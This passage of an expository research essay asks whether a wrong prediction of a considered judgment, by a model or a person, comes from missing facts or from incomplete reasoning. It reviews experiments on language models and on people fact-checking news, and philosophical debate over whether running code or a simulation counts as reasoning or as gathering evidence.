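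A model's written reasoning may not show the real cause of its mistake, so Chen and colleagues tested the labels. They asked the questions again under four conditions: with the original prompt, with a description of the relevant parts of the picture, with the relevant chemical knowledge, and with both additions. Experts checked the added text, which did not reveal the best explanation. The researchers ran the same test on Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model, using the 300 questions it had got wrong.

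| Model and type of error | Number of errors | Asked again | Picture described | Chemistry supplied | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, perception | 10 | 20% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4, knowledge | 30 | 17% | 23% | 70% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4, attribution | 100 | 14% | 17% | 16% | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, perception | 60 | 15% | 70% | 17% | 77% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, knowledge | 90 | 13% | 18% | 66% | 71% |
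| Qwen3-VL-8B, attribution | 150 | 12% | 15% | 14% | 16% |

Each percentage is the share of the original errors that a condition corrected. Simply asking again corrected 12% to 20% of them, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Without this comparison, one would attribute those corrections to the added facts.

The knowledge errors look like information gaps. Neither the picture nor the model's stored knowledge seems to have supplied the chemistry, and adding it fixed about two-thirds of these errors. The model may have stored some of this chemistry but not used it until it was supplied.

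Most of the attribution errors look like reasoning gaps, since the model had the facts and still chose wrongly. The same professor, who also hadn't seen the source papers, got 60 of GPT-5.4's 100 attribution questions right, and most of those he missed were outside his field. The added text may have left out measurements needed to decide which of several causes matters most, but this probably explains only a few of the errors, because on 90 of the 100 questions at least five of eight experts had picked the right answer without seeing the paper.

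The perception errors are the most instructive. Describing the picture fixed 8 of GPT-5.4's 10 errors and 42 of Qwen's 60, but the picture was already part of the input. The description added no new facts about the molecule. It did in words what the model had failed to do with the image. By the definitions in this report, these errors are reasoning gaps, and yet adding text fixed them. *An error that goes away when somebody supplies a fact doesn't prove that the fact was missing.*

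Chen and colleagues also tested whether more careful thinking would help without any added facts. They told three open models to find the evidence in the picture for each explanation before choosing one. Accuracy rose by 3.1 to 5.3 percentage points, so at least that much of the models' error came from a reasoning gap.

### Evidence a model can't use and evidence it can't see

*BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to predicting a person's judgment than the chemistry questions, which have published answers. It used public records from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, and asked models to predict which side of a bet a particular user would end up on and whether the user's next trade would be a purchase or a sale.

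Given only a description of the bet, GPT-5.4 predicted the final side with 53% accuracy, little better than a coin toss. Its accuracy rose to 70.75% when it was also given the user's recent history, and to 73.20% when the history was replaced with a short profile that a model had written from the user's past behaviour.

The profile can't contain more information about the user than the full history does, because of the data processing inequality. But it may cover more than the recent events the model otherwise saw, so the improvement may not come only from presentation. For individual trades, the profile did worse than the recent history (69.11% against 75.38%), presumably because a summary loses details that matter for the next move.

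Yang and colleagues distinguish two reasons for the remaining errors. In an *interface failure*, useful evidence exists but doesn't reach the model in a form it can use. In an *observability failure*, even strong evidence of the available kind can't determine the answer, because the decision depended on something outside the records, such as a limit on the user's funds or a private strategy. To estimate which is more common, they give models an "oracle", a stronger and better organised signal than a real system would have. If accuracy rises sharply, the original presentation caused the errors. If accuracy barely changes, the deciding facts may be missing from the records, although Yang and colleagues note that the labels could also be ambiguous.

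The distinction resembles the one between reasoning gaps and information gaps, but only if the oracle's signal could have been worked out from the history the model already had. If the signal includes new facts about the user, a jump in accuracy could indicate either gap.

Another simple check worth copying is to give models a random user's profile instead of the right one. In the study, accuracy was lower with the random profile, so the right profile helped because of its content, not because a longer prompt made the model think more.

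GPT-5.4 also got many of the same cases wrong with every form of history. The records may lack the deciding facts in these cases, or GPT-5.4 may misjudge them however one presents the evidence.

### Do the documents contain enough to answer?

Testers can also judge the documents before looking at the model's answers. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the documents sufficient if they let somebody give a plausible, definite answer to the question. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly on 93% of 115 difficult, human-labelled examples, so testers can use a model to apply the idea to large datasets.

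One might infer a reasoning gap from a wrong answer with sufficient documents, and an information gap from a wrong answer with insufficient ones. The first inference is mostly right. With sufficient documents, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave wrong answers to 14.3% of the questions in the 115-example set, and GPT-4o to 12.7%. Often the model had all the information it needed but failed to combine it, for example when the question required arithmetic. These are 2024 models, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. In some other cases in the study, the document disagreed with the official answer, which is not the model's fault.

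The second half is less reliable. On three larger sets of questions, the strongest models gave correct answers 35% to 62% of the time without sufficient documents. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. For others, the models combined the documents with stored knowledge. One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The documents listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model had to supply the role itself.

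Joren and colleagues think stored knowledge explains most of these correct answers. Some remained after they removed the questions a model could answer without documents, so the documents must have helped without being enough on their own.

Even the label "sufficient" depends on some background knowledge. A reader who learns only that Ali lives in Paris can't be certain which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Joren and colleagues count the text as sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, but the reader still has to know that no train runs from Texas to France. Sufficiency is a property of the question and the documents, while an information gap also depends on what the predictor has stored. A wrong answer with insufficient documents is therefore a reason to suspect an information gap, but a tester still has to check whether the model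 could have supplied the missing information itself.

### More thinking against more documents

These methods suggest a fairly simple experiment in which a researcher asks a model each question in four ways: with little thinking and no documents, with much more thinking, with documents, and with both. The researcher then checks which additions bring the model's forecast close to the slow judgment.

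| More thinking alone | Documents alone | Both together | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Don't help | Help | Reasoning gap |
| Helps | Help | Help | Reasoning gap: the document gave a result that the model could have worked out |
| Doesn't help | Help | Help | Information gap, or a calculation too long for the extra thinking time |
| Doesn't help | Don't help | Help | Both gaps: the model needs the facts and has to work on them |
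| Doesn't help | Don't help | Don't help | Unclear: wrong documents, poor reasoning or disagreement among people |

The blue whale example shows why both columns matter. If a model hadn't done the arithmetic, NOAA's page on Antarctic whales would still correct its forecast, so a tester who only gave the model documents would wrongly conclude that it lacked information.

DeVerna and colleagues ran a close version of this experiment on about 6,100 PolitiFact claims. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and tested each with and without summaries of PolitiFact articles. They scored the models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights PolitiFact's six labels equally.

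| Model | No documents | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 |

Reasoning added 0.06 for DeepSeek and 0.12 for OpenAI's models, while the summaries added between 0.53 and 0.64. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is access to the right information, not the ability to reason about it.

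Their experiment can't support the second part of that conclusion. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and for 98% of claims, the six summaries the model received included the right one. A model could score well by finding that summary and copying the verdict. Because the summaries already contained the slow judgment, they left little to reason about, which is probably why the reasoning models had almost no advantage when given them. If the documents had been budget tables, reasoning might have mattered more with documents than without, because the models would have had figures to calculate with.

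Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one is also imperfect, because they were trained differently and may differ in more than thinking time. It would be better to vary how long one model may think. Even then, as with Tu and colleagues' agents, a lack of improvement would be only weak evidence that the model had run out of useful reasoning.

A more basic problem is that a document can prompt reasoning as well as supply facts. A budget report might remind a model to check the totals or whether the claim allows for inflation, and either check could improve its forecast even if the report contained no totals. The picture descriptions in the chemistry experiment had this kind of effect. A document can also change how often a model answers. In Joren and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question in one dataset when it had no documents but only 18.6% when it had some, and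 some of its new answers were wrong.

For the Romney claim, a tester could deal with much of this by preparing several versions of the same document:

- the spending totals, without any verdict or commentary
- a report of similar length about the Massachusetts budget, with the totals removed
- the same report with false totals that show a fall in spending

If the report helps as much without the totals as with them, the improvement came from prompting, but if it helps much less, the totals mattered. The false totals show whether the model relies on the document. A model that reads them and still firmly calls the claim false is probably using stored information. The tester should also repeat every question with nothing added, since some errors disappear by chance.

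The tester chooses the documents in this experiment, so the results don't show whether a model would find them on its own. A model can fail to find a document that would have fixed its forecast.

Even with all these controls, a reasoning gap can look exactly like an information gap. This happens if the input is a message encrypted with RSA and the document contains the decrypted text, since enough computation would also have recovered the text. The difference may not matter to a developer who only wants better forecasts, because the document fixes the problem either way, but it does matter to one deciding whether to pay for more computing power.

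## Is running code or a simulation reasoning, or is it gathering evidence?

Suppose the input is a short computer program, and the question is whether it will print a number above 0.78. The program starts from 1, multiplies it by 1,664,525, adds 1,013,904,223 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 2³². It does this a thousand times, scales each remainder to a number r between 0 and 1, and prints the average of √(1 − r²). *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments* (Beisbart and Norton, 2012) reports that this calculation gives 0.774889, so the answer is no.

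A person who knows some statistics can estimate the answer without running the program. The values of r are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so the average should be close to π/4, or about 0.7854. With a thousand values it typically misses by about 0.007, so a result above 0.78 is roughly 78% likely. Running the program then takes the person from 78% to 0%, which feels like finding something out, even though the program and its starting number had already determined the answer. An ideal reasoner, who could do any amount of arithmetic instantly, would have said 0% at once and learned nothing from the run.

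If the same question were asked about many different starting numbers, a predictor that always answered 78% would have an average squared error of about 0.17, a little below the irreducible 0.19 in the governors example. Here, though, the whole error comes from a reasoning gap, which a laptop can close in a fraction of a second.

### Probabilities that change without new facts

Standard probability theory has trouble describing the step from 78% to 0% because it assumes that people already know everything that follows from what they know. The statistician L. J. Savage complained in 1967 that someone asked to bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate it first to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

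The philosopher Ian Hacking addressed the problem the same year in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, by loosening the theory so that people must be certain only of the logical truths they know. Under this version, a person can give a 10% chance that the hundredth decimal of π is 9, then work it out and become certain that it is, without being irrational at either point.

The statistician I. J. Good used the term *dynamic probability* for a probability that can change through thinking or calculation alone, with no new empirical evidence. Good applied the idea to chess. The rules and the position on the board determine the result of perfect play, but a player still revises the odds while looking further ahead.

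The 78% in the example is a dynamic probability. If the program had taken its starting number from the clock on Alice's computer, 78% would also have been the right forecast of what she would see. But the forecaster could not have improved that forecast by arithmetic without the clock reading. The number alone doesn't show which situation the forecaster is in.

### From mental arithmetic to the laboratory

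Running code or a simulation can be classed as reasoning if the input and the rules of computation fully determine the result, and as gathering outside evidence if the result depends on anything else.

| What the person does | What enters from outside the input | Reasoning or evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | Nothing except remembered facts | Reasoning |
| Using a calculator | Nothing, if it works | Reasoning |
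| Running supplied code on supplied tests | Nothing, if the input also fixes the version of the language | Reasoning |
| Making a Monte Carlo estimate, which uses random numbers | The random numbers | Reasoning, although the criterion as worded suggests otherwise |
| Running a simulation with parameters fitted to measurements | The measurements | Reasoning from outside evidence |
| Running code that calls a network or depends on real hardware | The server's reply or the machine's behaviour | Evidence |
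| Doing a laboratory experiment | The behaviour of the thing under test | Evidence |

The condition on supplied code matters because the same code can give different results in different versions of a language. Dividing 7 by 2 gives 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3. If the input contains a Python program but no version number, two careful people can run it and get different results. The predictor lacks a fact, namely which version Alice had installed.

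A simulation fitted to measurements combines reasoning with evidence. Beisbart and Norton describe simulating a pendulum that starts at rest at its highest point. The simulation assumes that the pendulum's acceleration stays constant for a tiny interval, moves it accordingly, then recalculates the acceleration and repeats. It also needs a value for the strength of gravity. A one-metre pendulum takes about 2.0 seconds to swing back and forth on Earth and about 4.9 seconds on the Moon, and the simulation can't determine where the pendulum is. Somebody had to measure gravity there. If the input includes that measurement, or the predictor remembers it, running the simulation adds no facts. If Alice timed a real pendulum to get the value, she gathered the outside evidence then, before she ran any code.

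Running code on real hardware can be reasoning or gathering evidence, depending on the question. Suppose Alice runs a sorting program on her laptop. The run is reasoning if she wants to know whether the program puts a given list in the right order. The same run is an experiment if she wants to know whether the program finishes within two seconds on that laptop, because that question is about the laptop.

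In a laboratory experiment, researchers get the answer by observing the thing under test. Beisbart and Norton's example is Robert Millikan, who suspended charged oil drops in an electric field to find the charge of an electron. He also had to reason, because he generalised from a few electrons to all of them, but he could not have done so without observing the drops.

The remaining case is the Monte Carlo estimate of π. Some Monte Carlo simulations get their random numbers from a physical source, such as a Geiger counter near something radioactive. The input doesn't fix when the counter clicks, so the estimate counts as outside evidence under the criterion as worded. This seems wrong, since nobody would call a Geiger counter's clicks evidence about π. Philosophers have argued over closely related cases for decades.

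### Is a computer proof an experiment?

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that reduced the problem to 1,834 configurations, which a computer checked in a calculation too long for any person to follow.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer proof of the four-color theorem brought experiments into mathematics, because mathematicians could accept the theorem only by trusting the empirical claim that the computer and its program were reliable. He wrote that knowledge of the theorem "must be qualified by the uncertainty of our instruments, computer and program" (quoted in the lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*).

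Tyler Burge defended the opposite view in 1998 by comparing computers to memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof often relies on remembering that an earlier step worked. She isn't experimenting on her brain when she does this. She is entitled to trust her memory without testing it first, unless she has a reason not to, and her conclusion rests on the earlier reasoning, not on a premise about how reliable her memory is. Burge thought people can rely on a computer in the same way when it carries out reasoning they understand.

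Yudkowsky argues in an essay on Read the Sequences that a brain is also a physical engine, so someone who adds 1 and 1 by pure thought learns exactly what they would learn by watching another engine go through the same steps. This supports putting mental arithmetic and using a calculator in the same category, whether that category is called thinking or observation.

Burge's argument is weaker for a machine whose steps nobody understands. If a neural network had approved all 1,834 configurations, mathematicians could have judged its answer only by its past accuracy, which is empirical evidence. But they could accept a proof that such a network wrote if a simple program had checked every step. The proof checker Lean now does this for proofs written by AI.

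Whether Tymoczko or Burge is right makes little difference to the distinction between information gaps and reasoning gaps. Even if the four-colour theorem rests partly on an empirical premise, that premise is about computers in general and contains no information about maps, so a predictor that got the theorem wrong would not be missing a fact about Appel and Haken's machine.

### Is a simulation an experiment?

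The same problem is harder for simulations because they are about the physical world. According to Beisbart and Norton, geneticists who used Monte Carlo simulations considered them much the same as ordinary experiments, and the philosopher Paul Humphreys placed them in a middle ground called "numerical experimentation".

Beisbart and Norton disagree. They recognise two ways a simulation could give somebody knowledge of the world. In *discovery*, a person observes something and records properties of it that were unknown before. In *inference*, a person transforms what they already know by steps that preserve its truth or its probability. A Monte Carlo simulation that gets its random numbers from a Geiger counter involves contact with the world, but the scientist doesn't discover anything about the counter. Only the distribution of the numbers matters, and the scientist specifies that in advance.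 A roulette wheel would work equally well, and so would a formula like the one in the program at the start of this section.

They use the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 to show what randomness contributes. Adding the numbers in a random order doesn't change the total. It is quicker to add 10,000 of them chosen at random and scale up, which will probably give an answer within 1.15% of the true total. The random draws determine which numbers to add, and a separate mathematical argument shows that the error is likely to be small.

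Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, extends the claim to computer simulations in general. People can learn something new from a simulation because nobody knew the conclusion before the run, even though it followed from the assumptions. Beisbart also uses the extended mind hypothesis, the idea that tools can be part of a person's thinking, to argue that someone who runs a simulation is carrying out the argument from the assumptions to the conclusion.

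On the other side, Parker (2009), in *Does matter really matter?*, holds that simulation studies are "material experiments in a straightforward sense". A computer is a physical object, and the scientist sets it up, intervenes on it and watches what it does. It can malfunction, like laboratory equipment. Beisbart and Norton reply that, by this argument, ordinary sums would count as experiments. When software adds 4,668,570,242 and 6,980,836,254, the hardware might fail, but the person who typed in the numbers isn't trying to learn about the processor.

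Barberousse, Franceschelli and Imbert (2009) also deny that the physical machine explains why simulations are informative. They attribute this to what the computer's states and the program's symbols stand for. In *Why computer simulations are not inferences*, Florian Boge takes a position in between, arguing that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments but that people neither use nor justify them as they would an argument. Boge prefers to call them "surrogate experiments", which scientists knowingly perform on the wrong kind of system.

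Much of this dispute is about which activity a simulation resembles. Parker and Boge have a good case that it resembles an experiment, since a scientist who changes a setting, runs the model overnight and checks the result is acting like an experimenter. But an information gap depends on where the facts came from, and Beisbart and Norton's argument about that is hard to reject. A simulated pendulum cannot reveal anything about real pendulums that its equations and its value for gravity don't already imply.

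### A better criterion, and where it fails

Beisbart and Norton's point about replacing the Geiger counter suggests a better wording of the criterion: *could a program written from the input and the predictor's stored knowledge replace the outside ingredient without materially changing the answer?* Such a program can replace a calculator or a Geiger counter, but not Millikan's oil drops, because its writer would already need to know the electron's charge. It also can't replace a server's reply unless the predictor already knows what the server would send.

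The new wording also handles an exception that Beisbart and Norton concede in a footnote. They accept that a simulation would be a real experiment if it took the right sort of random numbers from a physical device and nobody knew their distribution. No programmer could imitate such a device.

The criterion ignores how long the replacement program would take to run, so breaking an encrypted message counts as reasoning even when no existing computer could do it. The criterion is also hard to apply to faulty machines. In 1994 users found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382. If Alice had used one of these chips and trusted it, a predictor that did the division correctly would have mispredicted her judgment. A correct prediction would have required information about her chip, so this is an information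 gap even though the question is pure arithmetic. Such cases are rare enough to ignore in most datasets.

Hidden data is a more common problem. Suppose Alice wants to know how many hours passed in Apia, the capital of Samoa, between noon on 29 December 2011 and noon on 31 December. The answer is 24, although simple subtraction gives 48, because Samoa moved to the other side of the international date line and skipped 30 December. A program that handles time zones properly gets this right by using a time zone database that many programming languages supply. No one could derive the Samoan government's decision from arithmetic, but Alice may not notice that she has looked something up. Libraries also contain physical constants, word lists and sample datasets, and some download neural networks whose weights encode a great deal of information about their training material.

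A slow judgment may have used outside evidence even if Alice only ran some code. To check, whoever collects the labels would have to save the code, its library versions, any starting numbers and anything a server sent back. Someone else could then rerun the code without the libraries' data and see whether it still produced Alice's result.

### A predictor that cannot run code

Suppose Alice runs the program from the start of this section, and the predictor is a language model that cannot run code. The model can work through a few steps in writing. But the full program has a thousand steps, each multiplying numbers up to ten digits long, followed by a thousand square roots. Writing all of that out would take an enormous amount of text, and one early mistake would make everything after it wrong.

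The predictor's error is still a reasoning gap, but in practice the predictor is in much the same position as if the starting number were missing. The best it can do is forecast 78% from the statistics. A model that instead writes out a plausible-looking calculation and gives 0.791 with confidence will do worse.

When documents help a model and extra thinking doesn't, the model may be missing a fact or, as in the previous section's table, the calculation may be too long for it. These problems have different remedies, so a tester can often tell them apart by giving the model a sealed code interpreter, with no network connection and no data beyond the input. If the model's forecast then moves to the slow judgment, and does so again when the tester repeats the question, the model already had the facts it needed. If the forecast doesn't move, the tester learns less, because the model may have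 written the wrong program or the calculation may be too long even for the interpreter.

The sealed interpreter also has to exclude libraries that contain outside facts, such as the time zone database. With that database installed, the model would correct its answer about Samoa, and the tester would wrongly record a missing fact as a failure to calculate.

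## What changes when people may look things up?

Researchers study how outside evidence affects people's judgments by comparing closed-book conditions, in which people may not look things up, with open-book conditions, in which they may. Most of the useful experiments are about news, because articles are easy to collect and professional fact-checkers can provide verdicts for comparison. Researchers have mostly studied thinking and searching separately, with different articles and different people, so any comparison of the two effects is rough.

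### Thinking without searching

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, had about 600 people judge each of 16 real headlines twice. The first time, people had seven seconds to decide whether the headline accurately described something that had happened, while keeping a pattern of five dots in mind. Then they saw the headline again, with no dots and no time limit. About 400 other people answered only once, taking as long as they liked.

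After thinking, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. The estimated odds of calling a false headline accurate fell by about a third (a coefficient of −0.38 in log-odds), while the odds for a true headline hardly changed (−0.02). If 30% of people believed a false headline after seven seconds, about 23% would believe it after thinking. The two coefficients differ by 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.52), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

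Bago and colleagues found no sign that extra thinking pushes Democrats and Republicans further apart. People were more willing to believe headlines that suited their party, but this preference was as strong after seven seconds as after unlimited time. Some psychologists would have predicted a stronger preference with more time, on the theory that people use extra thinking mainly to defend their own political side.

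Participants received no new information between their two answers, though a few may have looked things up on their own computers. They used what they already knew, for example that a really sensational event would have been all over the news. A predictor with the same background knowledge could anticipate much of the change in their answers from the headline alone, just as it could anticipate the whale arithmetic.

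Asking the same person for a fast judgment and then a slow one can make the slow one less accurate, apparently because people stick with their quick answer. In the experiment, when a headline went against their party, people who had first answered in a hurry ended up less accurate than people who answered only once. The same thing happened with politically neutral headlines in an earlier test of 623 people.

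### Reading the whole article

A headline gives people very little information for judging whether a news story is true. *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) compared people who saw only the headline and opening lines of a popular article with people who saw the full text. Those who saw the full text agreed with professional fact-checkers more often, by 8.9 percentage points when the researchers hid the article's source and 5.9 points when they showed it.

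Knowing the source helped too. Among people who saw the full text, those who also saw that it came from a low-quality publisher were 7 points less likely to rate it true, and those who saw that it came from a mainstream publisher were 4.3 points more likely to.

The researchers supplied all of this, so nobody had to search for it. If a predictor's developers know that people read the full article, they can give the predictor the same text. But when people find their own evidence, the developers may not know what those people read.

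### What happens when people search

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on searching by the same team. The 3,006 Americans in Study 1 judged popular articles within 48 hours of publication. They could rate an article's central claim as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. The researchers asked a randomly chosen group to look for evidence from another source before answering. Professional fact-checkers, usually five per article, rated the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as correct.

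Searching made people more likely to believe the false or misleading articles. The share of ratings that called these articles true rose by 5.7 percentage points, from roughly 30% to 36%.

In Study 2, people rated an article, searched, and then rated it again. Among the 1,010 people who saw a false or misleading article, searching raised the share who rated it true by 7.1 percentage points. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated it false or misleading switched to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true switched to "false or misleading".

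Perhaps they searched too early, since fact-checks often take days or weeks to appear. Study 3 therefore gave the same articles to new people months later, and the effect was nearly as large. Study 4 used articles about COVID-19, which reputable outlets were covering heavily, and found a similar effect. In Study 5, people had to use Google, and a browser extension recorded the results they saw.

| Study | Design | Change in false articles rated true | Change in true articles rated true |
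|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2 | Same people before and after, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | Same people before and after, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Same people before and after, COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | Separate groups, Google required | +10.7 | +15.0 |

As the last column shows, searching also raised belief in true articles. In Studies 1 and 5, it raised belief in true articles more than in false ones, so people may have become slightly better at telling them apart. In the three studies where people had already committed to an answer, it raised belief in false articles more. Across all five studies, the most consistent effect of searching was to increase belief in the article being checked, whether it was true or false.

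*Testing the Effect of Information* also reports a search experiment, with results so close to Study 1's that the two papers probably describe the same data. It adds that searching did not change how often people correctly called a false article false or misleading. So, on balance, the extra people who believed false articles after searching must otherwise have said they couldn't determine the answer.

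### Where the false confirmation comes from

Aslett and colleagues suspect "data voids", topics on which a search engine has little reliable material to return. Low-quality sites often copy stories from one another, so a person who checks one may find several copies that appear to confirm it. In Study 5, 38% of people who searched about a false article saw at least one unreliable news site in their results, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one.

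Search terms made a large difference to whether people got unreliable results. One misleading article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that put "engineered" before "famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered". Searches in which people pasted a false article's headline or web address returned an unreliable result 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches.

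Searching raised belief in false articles among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but had practically no effect on people who saw only very reliable ones. This fits the data-void explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't assign the search results at random. People with less internet experience were more likely to paste the headline into the search box, and they may also have been easier to persuade.

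Searching can also lower belief in false material. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after an internet search, and the average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. By the time of the study, people could probably find plenty of reliable material on the virus. But a before-and-after comparison can't show that searching caused the fall, because Bago's participants also became more sceptical just by thinking again.

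That problem affects Study 2, which had no group that rated the article again without searching. If rethinking alone lowers belief in false news, the true effect of the search results may have been larger than 7.1 points. But nobody had rushed the participants the first time, so they may have had little rethinking left to do.

There are some more serious reasons for caution:

- Many people dropped out. In Study 5, 62% of the people in the search group left before the end, compared with 20% of the control group, partly because the search group's browser extension was awkward to use. The people who remained were similar on the characteristics that the researchers measured, but they may have differed in other ways.
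- The control groups could search if they wanted to, and in the first four studies some people in the search groups may not have bothered. Both would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.
- The fact-checkers often disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers kept only articles whose verdict would survive one fact-checker's change of mind, the effect pointed the same way but lost statistical significance in two of four studies.

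Some of the "wrong" answers were about articles that experts also found difficult. But five studies with effects in the same direction are hard to dismiss.

Suppose a predictor of slow judgments knows that an article is false and that Alice has just rated it false. For the people in Study 2, a forecast that research would confirm this rating would have been wrong at least 17.6% of the time. Knowing more about the article's subject wouldn't have helped, because the predictor would need to know what Alice typed into the search engine and what came back.

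It could guess some of this from the input. A model that notices an odd phrase such as "engineered famine" might expect people to search for it and find more of the same. But it can't tell from the article which people will include the word "engineered". (Two careful people can also reach different answers because they found different pages, which is a subject for the next section.)

### Why panels of searchers did well

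Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for or reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers' misinformation judgments*, seem to have found the opposite. The researchers had liberal and conservative crowd workers judge whether 374 articles were misleading, under three conditions:

- **No research.** Workers looked at the article and gave a judgment.
- **Individual research.** Workers searched for evidence before judging.
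- **Collective research.** Workers didn't search, but reviewed links that people in the individual condition had found.

Both kinds of research brought the two political sides closer together.

Workers' ratings matched journalists' ratings best when each worker did their own research. The researchers set aside one journalist's ratings and checked who came closest to them. Panels of sixteen or more workers who had searched came closer than a panel of three other journalists. This is encouraging for projects that need many careful labels, because crowd workers are much easier to hire than journalists.

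The freshness of the news doesn't seem to explain why searching can make individuals believe false news but also make panels' judgments match those of journalists. Most of Aslett's studies used articles that were only two or three days old, but in Study 3, searching still increased belief in false articles months after publication.

Differences in the instructions could matter a little. Aslett's team told people who found nothing from a trusted source to use the most relevant evidence they could find, even from a source they didn't trust. That instruction seems likely to mislead people, but an extra experiment with different wording gave similar results. The two teams also asked different questions. Aslett's participants judged an article's central claim, while Resnick's judged whether the article was misleading, and an article can be misleading even if its central claim is true.

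A better explanation is that the two teams measured different things. Aslett's main figures cover only belief in false articles, while Resnick's compare ratings across all articles, true and false. If searching raised every article's rating by the same amount, people would believe more false articles, but a measure of agreement such as correlation would not change. Study 1 came close to this, with rises of 5.7 points for false articles and 7.2 for true ones.

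A panel's majority can also be right when many of its members are wrong. In Study 1, people in the search group rated a false article as true about 36% of the time. If sixteen people each had a 36% chance of making that mistake independently, a majority of them would make it only about 8% of the time. Before searching, when each person's chance was 30%, a majority would make it about 3% of the time. Searching would still have made the panel worse, but the panel would rarely be wrong. Real errors are not fully independent, because several people may land on the same misleading page. Resnick's panels also included both liberals and conservatives, so some partisan errors would have cancelled out.

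The two results are compatible because they concern different targets. A predictor has to account for unlucky searches when the target is one person's researched answer, but mostly doesn't when the target is a large panel's average.

### Access to facts is not the same as understanding them

People who search often find relevant pages that they can't use. The clearest evidence comes from GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Experts wrote the questions so that a good search would not be enough to answer them.

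According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes on average. Specialists who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%. Leaving out questions on which specialists later recognised a flaw raises their score to 74%. (The best AI models now score well above the specialists, but the interest here is in what the people did.)

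Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. If we assume that people either knew an answer or guessed at random, the non-specialists knew about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%. This assumption is crude because people can often eliminate one or two options, but the estimate shows how little people gained from half an hour of searching.

The writers deliberately chose questions of this kind, so the 34% doesn't measure how well people do on ordinary questions. Half an hour is plenty of time to look up the spending totals in Romney's claim. But many slow judgments that developers would like to predict, such as whether a scientific paper's method is sound, are probably more like GPQA questions.

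How much open-book access helps depends partly on what a person already knows. Two people may both be allowed to use the whole web, but only one may know which term to search for or recognise the important line in a paper. The chemistry professor from the earlier section, who got 42.3% right outside his field, might need weeks of study rather than an afternoon with a search engine.

As with the professor's answers, a model that can answer the scientific question correctly may still poorly predict what a non-specialist will conclude after half an hour of research. Giving the model a document containing the right answer would make its predictions worse. It would need information about how far this person got in their research.

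### Giving people a briefing and letting them talk

Aslett's and Resnick's participants worked alone, but many slow judgments, including a jury's, come from groups that hear evidence and discuss it. Deliberative polls try to reproduce this with a random sample of citizens. The citizens answer a questionnaire, receive balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts and then answer the questionnaire again. If their opinions change, the briefing, the discussion or both could be responsible.

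Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, separated the two in Tanzania, which had recently discovered large reserves of natural gas. They surveyed about 2,000 adults, then showed 702 of them a half-hour video with arguments for and against various gas policies. They invited 401 randomly chosen members of this group to a two-day event in Dar es Salaam with small-group discussions and expert panels. The researchers telephoned everyone again some weeks later.

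The video alone raised scores on a quiz about gas by 0.13 standard deviations but had almost no effect on any policy opinion. Among people who were also invited to the event, support for selling gas abroad rose by nearly 0.3 standard deviations, and support for paying gas revenue directly to citizens fell by about 0.3. Support for spending the revenue quickly was strong at the start and stayed that way.

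Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation itself, not the information, caused these changes. That goes too far, at least if the aim is to separate facts from reasoning, because participants also received new facts in the event's question-and-answer sessions with experts. Their quiz scores rose by over 0.3 standard deviations, although the researchers could not statistically distinguish this from the smaller rise in the video group. Participants also spent two days on the subject, compared with half an hour for the video group. The experiment shows that a short briefing wasn't enough, but not that the participants needed only to think harder.

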